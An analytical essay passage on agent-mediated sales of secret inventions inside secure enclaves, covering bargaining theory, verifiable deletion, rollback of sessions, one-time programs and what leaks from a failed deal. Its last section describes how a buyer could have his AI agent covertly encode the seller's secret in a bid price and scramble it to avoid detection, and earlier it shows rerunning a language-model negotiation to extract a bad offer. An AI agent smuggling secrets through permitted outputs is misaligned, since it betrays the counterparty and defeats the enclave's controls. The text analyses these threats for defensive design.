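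The buyer pays because the inventor can still tell a competitor, which is the threat in Anton and Yao's argument. As an invented example, suppose the process is worth $10 million to the manufacturer if he alone has it, but only $3 million if his main rival has it too. After reading her notes, he could refuse to pay, but keeping her from telling the rival is worth up to $7 million to him. If the rival would pay her $1 million, she and the manufacturer have $4 million between them without an agreement and $10 million with one. Splitting the $6 million difference evenly gives her $4 million in total. In this case the sale takes place without an enclave, and adding one could change only how the two divide the money.

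Stephenson and colleagues' model has no rival firm, so a seller who discloses in it can't make this threat. The threat also fails if no competitor could use the process, or if the manufacturer thinks the chemist wouldn't carry it out. But a rival is also a problem for the enclave sale, because the chemist still knows her process after selling it for $6 million and could take it to the rival the next day. If the manufacturer is paying for exclusive use, he needs a contract that forbids this.

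A later article by the same economists (2002) covers partial disclosure, in which a seller gives away some of an idea to show what the rest is worth. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) considers innovators who have to disclose something to exploit an invention, for example to get a patent. When legal protection is weak, it finds an equilibrium in which competitors don't imitate small inventions, medium-sized ones involve a kind of implicit licensing, and innovators protect large ones mainly by secrecy. If this is right, enclaves would be most useful for the largest secrets, which also give a host the strongest reason to attack the hardware.

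Lawyers have looked at how firms manage in practice. Michael Burstein argues in the Texas Law Review (2012), in *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property*, that the usual account of the paradox treats information as a single lump that the owner either hands over or doesn't. Most valuable information has many parts, and some of them are safe to show. He describes how a small biotechnology firm licenses a drug compound to a large pharmaceutical company:

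1. The firm presents the compound to several possible partners. It tells them which disease the drug is for, which biological targets it acts on, and perhaps some early test results, but not its chemical structure.
2. An interested company signs a confidentiality agreement that allows it to use what it learns only to decide whether to do business. The firm then reveals more sensitive data on how well the compound works.
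3. The two sides sign a term sheet, an outline of the deal. Now the firm hands over the raw data, including the data on toxicity. It may show the structure to a few people or to an outside "clean team" that evaluates it for both sides.
4. The firm discloses the structure to the company when they negotiate the final contract.

Burstein argues that a patent doesn't explain why this works, because at such an early stage a competitor may be able to design around it. The firm relies on the order in which it reveals things, contracts, and the parties' concern for their reputations. Burstein is arguing against the claim that innovation needs stronger intellectual property rights, but his argument applies equally to the claim that it needs enclaves. The clean team already does part of an enclave's job, although its members still remember what they learned.

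Burstein's evidence is thin, as he acknowledges. It comes from the chief executive and the general counsel of one Boston-area firm, supported by some of the firm's documents. He offers his examples as "proof of concept" and draws no conclusion about how common the practice is. Staged disclosure also suits some secrets better than others. The chemist could describe her yield and let the manufacturer test a sample without naming the catalyst. But if the choice of catalyst is the whole invention, she has little to reveal in stages, and the claim that a cheap one exists may be enough to send the manufacturer's engineers looking for it. Staging can also delay bad news, because the drug company sees the toxicity data only after it has negotiated a term sheet and may do a lot of work before learning that the compound is dangerous.

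Some deals do seem to fail despite these methods. Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, analyzed 1,646 start-ups that received funding in the 1990s to study corporate venture capital, in which an established corporation invests in a start-up. Where intellectual property protection was weak, such investments were less likely if the start-up's invention was aimed at the corporation's own industry. Where protection was strong, an overlap in industry made them more likely.

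A corporation in the same industry can do the most for an invention and can also copy it most easily. Fear of imitation therefore explains both the pattern and its reversal under strong protection. If start-ups simply disliked dealing with companies in their own industry, we wouldn't expect strong protection to reverse the pattern. This fear puts the chemist in an awkward position, because the manufacturer who can make $10 million from her process is the sort of buyer she has reason to avoid. Dushnitsky and Shaver suggest that the same pattern may explain technology licensing between start-ups and established firms, which is closer to her case.

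It is still only a correlation, and industries with strong patents differ from those with weak ones in many other ways. Every start-up in the sample got funding, so the study can't show how many inventions went unfunded. A fair estimate of what enclaves could add would therefore be smaller than the $8 million in the chemist's example. It would be largest where the best buyer is also a competitor, the law protects the invention poorly, and the seller can't reveal it piece by piece.

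### Forgetting as a move in a game

Being able to forget helps in several situations, including the sale of an invention. Schlegel and Sun formalize the pill from their thought experiment as an object, called X, that they can add to any game.

Game theorists draw a game as a tree in which every branch is a possible move. An information set is a group of positions that the player cannot tell apart when it is his turn, so he has to choose the same action at all of them. With perfect recall, two positions belong to the same information set only if the player has seen and done exactly the same things on the way to both. Taking X merges information sets. The player remembers taking it, the other players see him take it, and what he has forgotten doesn't come back. Taking X does not change anyone's payoffs.

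In the smallest example, player 1 chooses A or B, and player 2 sees the choice and then picks a or b. Player 2 has two information sets and four possible plans, such as "a after A, b after B". If he takes X, he can no longer tell the two positions apart, which leaves only two plans, always a or always b. Suppose A and B are two catalysts the chemist might have used, and a and b are the manufacturer's attempts to copy her with the corresponding catalyst. He picks the right catalyst every time if his memory is intact, but after taking X he has to guess, as if he had never read her notes.

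Forgetting can help a player only because other people treat him differently once they know he will forget. If he were acting alone, he could get the same benefit by ignoring what he knew.

In Schlegel and Sun's own version of the information sale, a US agent in the Soviet Union wants to sell the KGB a list of American agents. It works like the chemist's sale with the pill, except that the KGB also keeps the seller in custody while it checks the names. The KGB has no reason to reject a list it wants, because rejecting the list means forgetting it. The KGB can also insist that the spy take X, so that he can't sell the names again. The manufacturer would no doubt like the same assurance from the chemist, but deleting a program in an enclave doesn't erase the chemist's own memory.

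The game tree for this sale has four possible states of the world. In two, the information changes what the buyer should do. In the other two, it makes no difference to him, though a third party might want it. Here, unlike in Theorem 1, it makes sense for some deals to fail. A buyer who finds the information useless to him can give it back by forgetting it, and the seller can offer it to someone else.

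### When the seller benefits from forgetting

So far the buyer has been the one who forgets, but forgetting can also benefit the seller. Schlegel and Sun credit the cryptographer Wei Dai with an example in which a pharmacist sells the same customer one pill a day for two days. The customer values the pill at the same amount on both days, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the pharmacist thinks every amount in that range is equally likely. The customer can't store pills.

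A pharmacist who remembers the customer charges 0.30 on the first day. If the customer buys, the pharmacist concludes that the pill must be worth a lot to him and charges 0.60 on the second day. If he doesn't, the price stays at 0.30. The customer expects this, so he buys on the first day only if the pill is worth at least 0.60 to him. A customer who values it at exactly 0.60 gains 0.30 in total whether he buys on both days or waits for the second, and anyone who values it less does better to wait. This divides the possible customers into three groups:

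- Forty percent value the pill at 0.60 or more. They buy on both days and pay 0.90 in total.
- Thirty percent value it at between 0.30 and 0.60. They buy only on the second day and pay 0.30.
- Thirty percent value it at less than 0.30 and never buy.

The average revenue is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.45. (The paper states this total correctly, but the sum it prints swaps the weights of the first two groups, which would give 0.39.)

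If the pharmacist takes X and forgets the first visit, he charges 0.50 on both days. Buying on the first day can't raise a customer's price on the second, so the half who value the pill at 0.50 or more buy it twice. He earns 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.50. He earns less when he remembers, because customers then try to hide how much they value the pill.

Customers do worse when the pharmacist forgets. On the same assumptions, their average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, and the combined gain of the pharmacist and his customer falls from 0.775 to 0.75. Credible forgetting helps the party who can commit to it, but whether it increases the total gain depends on the game. In the chemist's case it does, because the alternative is no sale.

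The manufacturer may be in the customer's position. If he expects to meet the chemist again next year, he won't want her to remember that his agent was ready to pay $7 million. An enclave that deletes the transcript for both sides lets his agent bid openly. If the sale goes through, she will still learn something from the price about what he can afford.

### Forgetting a reputation

Memory also lets negotiators build a reputation for stubbornness. Schlegel and Sun set a bargaining model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul in a carpet bazaar. A vendor asks $10,000 for a rug he values at $2,000. A visitor who would pay up to $12,000 offers $4,000. Each thinks there is some probability π that the other is a stubborn type who will never change their price.

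In the equilibrium, both players pretend to be stubborn, and each concedes at a random time if the other hasn't already. The probability of having conceded by time t is 1 − e^(−βt/3), where β measures their impatience. A player who isn't stubborn gives up by time −3 log(π)/β, because by then he is convinced that the other player is stubborn. This limit is later when π, the probability that a player is stubborn, is smaller. Either player would gain $2,000 by conceding at once, and on average he gains no more than that in the equilibrium. The rug is worth $10,000 more to the visitor than to the vendor, so waiting wastes about $6,000 of the possible gain.

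If the visitor takes X, he keeps forgetting how long he has been at the bazaar, so the vendor's hours of refusal no longer affect him. In the equilibrium that Schlegel and Sun construct, the visitor always offers $4,000, and the vendor, who has seen him take X, concludes that waiting is pointless and sells. If the visitor neither takes X nor concedes, the vendor decides that he must be truly stubborn and sells anyway.

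This saves the lost time but gives the visitor a very good price, and it assumes that only he has access to X. If the vendor is stubborn, the visitor will stay indefinitely without noticing that he should leave. A time limit like the one in the enclave program would at least end the visit. Similarly, a principal might use forgetting as a bargaining tactic by sending an agent that can't be worn down because it starts afresh every few minutes.

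Sometimes forgetting doesn't help unless others forget too. In another of the paper's examples, the mafia extorts money from a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, which frightens the rest into paying more. If a single owner forgets the earlier murders, the mafia still has a reason to kill him, because the other owners will hear of it. If all of them publicly take X together, Schlegel and Sun find an equilibrium in which the owners offer little and the mafia accepts. For agents in enclaves, this would mean a buyer can keep a reputation for ruthlessness as long as some of the sellers he deals with keep records.

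### Disclosure without forgetting

In theory, commitment can also make disclosure safe, without requiring the buyer to forget. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes games in which a player can choose to reveal a secret only to someone who has already committed to using it in an agreed way. The recipient keeps the knowledge but can't exploit it.

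In their example, country 1 proposes a division of disputed territory, and if country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, which a strong country 2 rejects. Country 2 could prevent this by inviting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defenses, where country 1 could then launch a sneak attack. Without an inspection, country 1 has to guess between two locations, and it would lose more by guessing wrong than it would gain by guessing right, so it doesn't attack. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens even though both sides would have preferred a settlement.

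Schlegel and Sun use a similar story, in which generals inspect each other's bases, negotiate and then take X. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, each country instead hands its decisions to a commitment device, which can be a computer program that reads the other side's program before acting. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device is committed to offering a fair division and not exploiting the weak point. If country 1 submits any other device, country 2 reveals nothing and adopts the policy that hurts country 1 most.

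They prove a folk theorem, a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. With these devices, the players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what he could secure while the others were punishing him. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that ordinary bargaining can't guarantee efficiency when both sides have private information. The chemist may ask for too much and the manufacturer may offer too little, and a sale that would have benefited both falls through. Neither needs these tactics if each can prove what the deal is worth to them, and only to a counterpart bound to use the proof fairly.

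The inventor's program discloses if the buyer's cooperates, and the buyer's cooperates if the inventor's discloses. If each has to simulate the other before deciding, the simulations may never end. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having the programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε, which eventually ends the chain. A cheat can exploit this, but his gain is at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game. If ε is 1 percent and the highest payoff is $10 million, that is about $203,000.

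In the model, the device controls everything the buyer does after the disclosure. To make that commitment, a manufacturer who remembered the chemist's process would have to bind every plant and laboratory he owns for as long as the process had value. With deletion, he has to give up control of only one program in one session, which is much less to ask of him and much easier for her to check.

DiGiovanni and Clifton write that their scheme needs more mutual transparency and a stronger ability to commit than today's institutions or AI systems have. A neural network's commitments may be hidden in its parameters, where another agent can't read them. Their partial solution, proposed two years before the NDAI zone, is to let the agents place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other's full code and report only what the commitment devices allowed, and the box would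 delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. The box requires more of the agents than an NDAI zone does, because the copies have to understand each other's code, whereas the chemist only has to trust the program that controls what leaves the enclave.

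## What does deletion mean here, and what can be verified?

The outline of the negotiating program ended with a single line, `erase_session()`. The version by Bottazzi and Park doesn't have even that. If the agents fail to agree, their program returns nothing and stops, and they make its guarantees conditional on the security of the enclave and of the program inside it. Suppose the chemist's talks fail, and she gets a message that the program has deleted her process. She could take this to mean any of three things:

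- The program has erased the session's state.
- No copy of her process exists anywhere, apart from her own.
- Nothing the manufacturer does from now on will depend on what his agent read.

The chemist cares most about what the manufacturer does. A copy that nobody opens does her no harm. But a program can erase only what it holds, so erasing the session doesn't ensure that the manufacturer will behave as if he had never seen the process. The chemist also has to know that no copy got out, which is the hard part to check.

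His later behavior is poor evidence of whether her information was deleted. He might start using her catalyst next year because his own laboratory found it, or he might have kept a copy and be waiting to use it. Even without a copy, he may learn something from the "no deal" result that changes his plans.

### Why a receipt can't show that no copy exists

Suppose two manufacturers have each received the chemist's notes by email. One erases his only copy, while the other saves a second copy on a memory stick before erasing the first. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so both can send her the same log files and signed certificate, and let her inspect an empty disk. The dishonest manufacturer can supply any proof she would accept from the honest one.

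Professional data erasure has the same limit. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard US guide, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. In the July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each device that records its serial number, the method and tool used, and who did the work. They add that unless an organization has tracked its devices all along, these records can't show that it wiped every device that held the data, only that it wiped particular ones.

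Attestation gives the chemist a different kind of evidence, about what could have happened to her notes before the deletion. The argument has three steps:

1. The attestation report shows which program is running in the enclave, and only that enclave can decrypt her notes.
2. She or her auditor has read the program and found nothing in it that could store the notes permanently or send them out, except as the output rule allows.
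3. The hardware prevents everyone else from reading the enclave's memory.

If all three hold, the notes were never anywhere someone could have copied them. She does all her checking before she sends anything, so she verifies the deletion, as far as anyone can, before it happens. Reading the program takes the most work, because it means reading all the measured software, not just the few lines that handle the bargaining.

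A receipt is still useful because the program can sign it just before stopping, to state that it has erased the session, and the chemist then knows that the program reached that line. She can't learn this from the attestation report made at the start of the session, which only identifies the program that the host loaded. The host can also pause the enclave so that `erase_session()` never runs. The program's time limit doesn't help, because a paused program can't check the clock. Her notes then stay encrypted in the machine's memory for as long as the host keeps the power on, and during that time he can try to get the key out of the chip. If no receipt arrives, she should assume that her notes are still in memory.

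### Erasing the key instead of the data

The safest design leaves very little to erase. When the enclave starts, the hardware generates a random key for encrypting its memory. The program has no permanent disk, so its files exist only in the encrypted memory, and its logging is off. At the end, the program overwrites the notes and its own keys, and the hardware discards the memory key when the enclave shuts down. The host may have copied the memory during the session, but those copies are encrypted with a key that no longer exists.

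This is cryptographic erasure, which NIST calls "cryptographic erase". The final version of NIST's guidelines, Revision 2 by Chandramouli and Hibbard, appeared in September 2025. NIST's announcement of the guidelines defines sanitization in general as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". According to the July draft, cryptographic erasure does this by sanitizing the encryption key and leaving the ciphertext in place. It typically takes a fraction of a second, however much data there is. NIST considers a key destroyed only if nobody can afterwards recover any information about its value.

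Overwriting the data itself may not delete it. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that flash drives contain spare cells and move data around to spread the wear, so overwriting a file may leave an older version in cells the user can't reach. Cloud storage customers have no access to the physical drive, so erasing the encryption key may be their only option.

The draft attaches conditions to the method. All the data must have been encrypted before it reached the storage device, because encrypting a disk later doesn't erase the readable data already on it. Whoever does the erasing must know where the key is and destroy every copy of it. If a backup service or an escrow agent also has the key, someone could use it to recover the data years later. In the final version, NIST clarified when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. For the chemist, the simplest rule is that the key should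 never leave the enclave.

The phrase "for a given level of effort" also matters, because the ciphertext is only as safe as the weaker of the key and the encryption algorithm. If her process will be valuable for twenty years, the encryption has to hold that long, and no one can verify today that it will.

### Where the process could survive

An enclave program can keep data across restarts by sealing it, which means encrypting it with a key that the hardware derives from a secret in the chip and the program's measurement. After a restart, the same program on the same chip gets the same key and can decrypt the data. This is useful for most applications. *MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses sealed keys so that an AI system's stored memories survive when its enclave restarts. But erasing a sealing key does not delete the sealed data, because the chip can derive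 the key again. The negotiating program should therefore never seal anything the agents have disclosed. If it needs disk space during the session, it can encrypt the disk with a random key that exists only in memory.

A crash can also expose the chemist's notes. When a program crashes, many operating systems write its memory to disk so that engineers can look for the fault. They may also move memory to disk when memory runs short. In both cases, the operating system inside the enclave writes the data, so the notes can end up in readable form on a disk that the host controls. Whoever builds the system has to switch these features off and include the settings in the measurement. Enclave hardware usually also has a debugging mode, which lets the host look inside the enclave. The attestation report shows whether this mode is on, and the chemist's software should refuse to connect if it is.

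A language model's intermediate results for the text it has processed are kept in GPU memory, so that the whole conversation doesn't have to be reprocessed for each new word. Software that serves many users often keeps these results after a conversation ends, in case the next one starts the same way. In 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits showed that on several makes of GPU, though not on the NVIDIA chips they tested, one program could read data that another had left behind. They used this to listen in on a language model's answers. The operator of the negotiation can guard against such leaks by reserving the GPU for a single session, turning off the reuse of intermediate results between conversations, and resetting the chip before anyone else gets it.

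If the model runs in a separate enclave, that enclave needs the same treatment. Model services commonly log requests to bill customers or detect abuse, and a firm may have a legal duty to keep some of its records. The negotiating program can check the measurement of the model's enclave, but this helps only if an auditor has confirmed that the measured software doesn't log what it receives.

The agents themselves may be built to keep memories. Zhou and colleagues describe a trend toward a shared memory service that many agents can use. In their example, a user tells a chat agent that he wants to write a game in Python, and a coding agent later looks this up without asking him. The service extracts facts, converts them into searchable forms and combines them with what it has already stored. If the manufacturer's agent used such a service, it might save the chemist's catalyst there, and deleting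 the transcript would not remove that entry. Zhou and colleagues protect the memories from the cloud company, but the manufacturer owns them and could still read them. His agent should therefore be given a read-only copy of whatever it needs to know, and the tool list that both sides approve should contain nothing that can write to a memory outside the enclave.

Training the model on the session would be worse, because traces of the process may end up spread over billions of weights. The only dependable way to remove one document's influence afterwards is to retrain the model without it. Training is easy to prevent. The program loads the weights, uses them without changing them, and discards them at the end, and an auditor can confirm from the code that it contains no training step.

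The last place is the network. Every message to the enclave passes through the host, who can keep an encrypted copy. If the enclave used the same private key for years, someone who extracted it later could read all the old messages. The usual protection is forward secrecy, in which the enclave and the chemist's computer generate temporary keys for each session and must both destroy them afterwards. A future quantum computer could still break the methods that most connections have used to agree on keys, so if her secret must be kept for a long time, she should insist on one of the newer methods designed to resist this.

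### Running the same session twice

A host can also undo a deletion without reading the process. Suppose the agents need several days to negotiate, and the program seals its state every hour so that a power failure doesn't ruin the talks.

1. At noon on Tuesday, the program saves a sealed file. The agents have discussed the process but haven't settled on a price. The manufacturer, who rented the machine, copies the file.
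2. On Wednesday the talks fail. The program reports "no deal", erases its memory and deletes the file.
3. On Thursday the manufacturer puts his copy of the file back and starts the program again. It is the genuine program on the genuine chip, so the hardware gives it the sealing key. It opens the file and carries on from Tuesday noon.

This is a rollback. The manufacturer still can't read the process, but he gets another attempt to buy it cheaply, and the chemist's agent doesn't know there was an earlier one. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the conversation will go differently each time. If her agent would accept a bad offer in one run out of fifty, a hundred runs give him an 87% chance of at least one acceptance. He may also learn a little from the result of each run. She can't detect the reruns through attestation, because the report is correct every time.

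Recent chips are designed to stop the host's software from putting old data back into the memory of a running enclave, so the main danger is that the host restores old versions of saved files. The simplest defense is to save nothing. The program then generates a new key pair each time it starts, and it can't decrypt messages that the chemist sent to the previous session. A crash therefore ends the talks unless she sends her notes again. If she does so after every crash, a host who can cause crashes gets extra runs, so she should decide beforehand how many restarts she will tolerate.

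If the program has to save its state, it needs a way to tell the latest file from an old one. Engineers call this state continuity. One method uses a hardware counter, a number in the chip that can only go up. The program raises it at every save and writes the new number into the file, and after a restart it rejects any file whose number is out of date. Such counters are slow and wear out after many updates, though a single negotiation needs only a few. A crash between updating the counter and saving the file can leave the program with no file it will accept. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (Zhao, Choi and colleagues, 2019) names two systems, ICE and Ariadne, that aim to prevent rollback to an old file and still let the program continue after a crash. On a rented virtual machine, the counter may itself be software run by the cloud company, which can reset it.

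Another method keeps the number on several machines. In ROTE, a system that Sinisa Matetic and colleagues published in 2017, enclaves on different machines store each other's counters, and a restarted program gets the latest value from the group. This avoids the slow hardware, but somebody has to keep the extra machines running. It also fails if one party controls enough of the machines to roll them all back together, so the manufacturer shouldn't pick them.

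The program can also record the end of each session on a public blockchain and check for that entry before it resumes. Nobody can easily remove the entry, but each one requires a fee and a wait, and outsiders can see that a session took place. Because the host controls the enclave's network connection, he can try to show the program an old version of the blockchain from before the entry. The program therefore needs independent evidence of how recent its copy is.

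In a negotiation, the two principals can do the same job with less overhead. The program can refuse to resume a session unless both principals sign a new request that includes a random number it has just generated. The chemist's software has a record that the talks ended on Wednesday, so it won't sign on Thursday. The program can't resume a session while either side is offline, but two parties who want a deal can presumably be online at the same time.

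### Programs that can run only once

*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) defines a stricter, cryptographic version of this idea: a program that its holder can run on only one input of his choice and that reveals nothing beyond the result. The chemist could give the manufacturer such a program with her process hidden inside it. He would enter his plant's data, learn what yield to expect, and be unable to try again with different data.

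Software alone can't do this, because anyone can copy software and run the copy. The design therefore adds a very simple chip, called a one-time memory, that holds two keys, one for the input 0 and one for the input 1. When the user chooses an input, the chip checks that a tamper-proof bit is still 0, sets it to 1, and releases the chosen key. After that it gives only an error. The rest of the program is a garbled circuit, a scrambled version of the computation that needs one key for each bit of input. The manufacturer can run the program on his chosen input, but to try another he would need keys that the chips will no longer release.

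Schlegel and Sun describe one-time programs as running exactly once and provably deleting all their secrets. The original definition is weaker. In the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the chip never again accesses the key that the user didn't choose, even to erase it, because a chip can leak the data it handles. The manufacturer also keeps the scrambled program and the keys he received, so he can repeat the same calculation as often as he likes, but he can't do a new one.

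Zhao and colleagues built a working version from ordinary parts for less than $500, using a protected mode of Intel processors and a security chip that stores a flag. The program checks the flag and flips it before doing anything else. Because the flag is on the chip, cloning the hard disk doesn't reset it. If the machine crashes halfway, the program may never produce a result, so "at most once" is more accurate than "exactly once". In their example, a company sells a device that performs a private genetic test. Preparing the device takes 5.6 seconds, and running the test takes 34 seconds.

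Zhao and colleagues assume that the buyer, who has the device in his own building, may clone the disk or tap the pins on the circuit board but cannot examine the inside of a chip. This assumption seems reasonable for a genetic test, but less so for a $10 million process. They also worry that someone could remove the memory modules while the program is running and read them elsewhere. Where the memory is removable, they suggest decrypting the seller's data in small pieces, so that an attacker gets perhaps a hundredth of it. That works well for a database with a hundred records, but the chemist's secret may be one line naming a catalyst, and a single piece could contain all of it.

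Eldridge, Goel and colleagues, in *One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware* (2022), avoid general-purpose enclaves, partly because researchers have repeatedly broken them. They instead use a feature of modern phones and cloud backup services that they call a counter lockbox, which stores a key under a password and destroys it after too many wrong guesses. In the simplest form of their scheme, half of the lockboxes for each bit of input have the password 0 and half have the password 1, in an order the user doesn't know. The user tries his bit on all of them. The lockboxes that match release their contents, and the others destroy theirs because they allow only one attempt. To get the contents of both sets, he would have to guess the order, and with enough lockboxes he would almost certainly fail.

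The number of lockboxes grows quickly with the length of the input. An input of 192 bits, or 24 characters of ordinary text, needs 7,224 lockboxes, and one of 300,000 bits, or 37,500 characters, needs about 5.9 million. Eldridge and colleagues estimate that a $300 iPad can hold 1,024 lockboxes, but a developer would have to bypass Apple's restrictions to use them. Storing 24 characters of plant data would therefore take eight iPads, and 37,500 characters would take 5,748, costing about $1.7 million. A different technique could cap the total at about 10,500 lockboxes for inputs of any length, but it still takes too much computing time to be practical. Eldridge and colleagues call the present uses of their constructions "somewhat limited".

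One-time programs address the rollback problem better than the deletion problem. In principle, a whole negotiation could be a single function that takes the manufacturer's instructions as input and returns a price or a refusal. But this would require turning two language models and their conversation into a garbled circuit, which is far beyond what any of these systems attempts. A real NDAI zone can use a much smaller part of the idea by flipping a flag in protected hardware before the agents start talking, and accepting that it will sometimes lose the session to a crash.

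### Proofs from full memory and from quantum physics

A device can prove that it has erased its old data if it is small enough. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a way to do this in 2010 for simple embedded devices, such as sensors. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's memory, and the device sends back an answer that it can compute only if it has kept all of that data. A correct answer shows that there was no room left for anything else. The verifier must know exactly how much memory the device has, and that the device can't store data elsewhere or get help. *One Time Programs with Limited Memory* (Durnoga, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2015) makes a similar assumption to build one-time programs without special chips, and also assumes a limit on how much data can leak out. A cloud server is connected to practically unlimited storage, so filling its memory with random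 data would show only that this machine had erased the chemist's process, and a copy could remain on another machine.

Quantum encryption can avoid the copying problem, because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. In 2020, Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam described a way to encrypt an ordinary message in quantum states so that the recipient can later prove he has destroyed it. He makes a measurement that ruins the message and sends back the result as a certificate. If the certificate is correct, he can't recover the message even if he later gets the key. But the certificate only proves that he gave up a message he hadn't read. A buyer's agent has to read the process to judge it, and once the agent has decrypted the text, it can copy it like any other text. Later schemes allow some computation on the data while it is still encrypted, but running a language model that way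 would take quantum computers far beyond today's.

### The claims and their assumptions

The table sets out what the chemist could be told about the deletion and what she would have to believe in each case.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The program has erased the session's state | A message that the program signs at its last step | The program erases what its code tells it to, and nobody else has its signing key |
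| Encrypted copies are useless | A design in which random keys exist only inside the enclave and end with it | The encryption holds for as long as the process has value, and no copy of a key got out |
| No readable copy exists elsewhere | Attestation before disclosure, and a review of all the measured software | The reviewers missed no way out, and the hardware kept the host from looking in |
| The agents and the model have kept nothing | Fingerprints of the weights, a read-only memory and an approved list of tools | The fingerprints and the list cover every component that could store something |
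| Nobody can resume the session | No saved state, or a counter or signed approval that the program checks first | The host can't reset the counter, and the chemist doesn't approve endless restarts |
| A particular device has no room for the old data | A proof of secure erasure | The device's memory is of known size and it had no outside help |
| The recipient can no longer read an encrypted message | A quantum deletion certificate | He had not decrypted it before he destroyed it |
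| The manufacturer's later decisions don't depend on the process | No direct evidence; she can only infer it from the absence of copies | The result of the talks told him nothing he can use |

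## What can still be learned from the result of a failed deal?

Even if the hardware is perfect and the program erases every copy of the chemist's notes, the manufacturer can infer something about her process from the result, "no deal", and the instructions he gave his agent. Stephenson and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a fully secure enclave, in which neither side learns more about the other's secret than the final outputs reveal. How much the outputs reveal depends on what the program releases.

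Mardziel, Hicks and colleagues (2012), in *Knowledge-Oriented Secure Multiparty Computation*, raise the same problem for cryptographic protocols that compute a joint result from private inputs. Researchers had mostly studied how to compute a result securely, and seldom whether the result itself was safe to reveal. One of their examples compares two secret numbers between 1 and 10, which could be the lowest price a seller will accept and the highest a buyer will pay, in millions of dollars. If the buyer's limit is 5, he learns only whether the seller's minimum is among the lower five values or the upper five. If his limit is 1 and a sale turns out to be possible, he learns, without breaking the protocol, that her minimum is exactly 1.

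### What the manufacturer can infer

In Stephenson and colleagues' model, where every value ω from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the manufacturer's best estimate before the talks is 0.5, or $10 million. Suppose he tells his agent to walk away if ω is below 0.4, or $8 million, and to buy otherwise. If the talks then end in no deal, he learns that ω is below 0.4, and his estimate falls to 0.2, or $4 million. The agent would buy the chemist's process, where ω is 0.5, but not one worth $7 million to him. If the inventor of that second process came back a year later, he would start from an estimate of $4 million.

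The pharmacist in Schlegel and Sun's example makes the same kind of inference from whether the customer buys on the first day, and he can discard that inference by forgetting the customer. The manufacturer's agent can forget too, but the manufacturer must learn the result, so he keeps whatever he infers from it.

The manufacturer can infer less from a failed deal if deals also fail for other reasons. Stephenson and colleagues consider a buyer's agent that randomly offers too little half the time, so that the seller's agent leaves whatever the invention is worth. If the manufacturer's agent makes these errors and also walks away when ω is below 0.4, 70% of sessions fail, and the average ω among the failures is 0.41. A failed deal then lowers his estimate only from $10 million to about $8.3 million, but the errors prevent half the worthwhile sales.

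The manufacturer could infer more if the program gave a reason for the failure. If the reason was "too expensive," he could conclude that his agent thought the process worked, and knowing that something can be done is often valuable. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, where merely announcing a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have steered rival programs away from dead ends. The chemist has a similar problem before the session starts, because she has to tell the manufacturer roughly what her process does to get him to attend, and the enclave doesn't protect what she tells him then.

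### What outsiders can infer

Other people may draw conclusions just from learning that two parties talked. Schlegel and Sun mention a large company considering buying a smaller one. If investors hear of its interest, the smaller company's share price may rise so far that the purchase no longer makes sense.

Malmendier, Opp and Saidi (2016), in *Target revaluation after failed takeover attempts*, studied how the target's value changed after unsuccessful bids from 1980 to 2008. Investors valued targets of cash bids 15% higher on average after the failure, while the price of targets that had been offered the bidder's shares returned to its level before the announcement. The difference lasted, and neither later takeover bids nor changes in how the companies were run explained it. In their 2012 working paper of the same title, they conclude that cash bids most likely reveal that the market had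 undervalued the target. Bradley, Desai and Kim (1983) reached the opposite conclusion, which Malmendier and colleagues attribute to a bias in how the earlier study built its sample.

The comparison with an enclave is loose, because takeover bids are public and a session in an enclave need not be. But the cloud company can see that a machine was running, and anyone can see a deposit in a public smart contract. A rival who learns that the manufacturer's agent spent three hours with the chemist's agent may guess that the chemist has found something. The operator could hide real sessions among empty ones of the same length, but would have to pay for the extra machine time.

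### How an agent can pass on what it has read

The manufacturer can go further and tell his agent to encode the chemist's process in its output. The agent is then using a covert channel, a permitted output that deliberately carries forbidden information. (Side channels, where information escapes through physical traces of the computation, are a matter of hardware.)

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) described this danger long before enclaves existed. A customer gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its owner. A leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a customer who gets wrong results has evidence for a complaint. One way to leak data is through the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy and the program can choose an amount that encodes some of the data. Restricting the form of bills can reduce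 the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but reducing it to zero is much harder. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and used "covert" only for effects that nobody intended as communication, such as how busy the computer is.

In a negotiation, the price can leak information just as the bill can. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers number every combination of 1,000 catalysts, 500 temperatures and 20 pressures. There are ten million combinations, one for each whole-dollar price up to $10 million. His agent could read the notes, look up the number of the right combination and bid that many dollars. Less conspicuously, it could encode only the catalyst in the last three digits, so that a bid of $1,900,417 means catalyst 417. If the agent also scrambles the number with a secret key from the manufacturer, nobody else can tell that the digits mean anything.

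After a failed deal, this works only if the program releases the bids. The program outlined earlier releases two words, but the principals may be tempted to ask for more, such as how close the agents came. A partial sale also releases a price. If the chemist brings ten processes and the manufacturer buys the cheapest, its price can carry information about the other nine.

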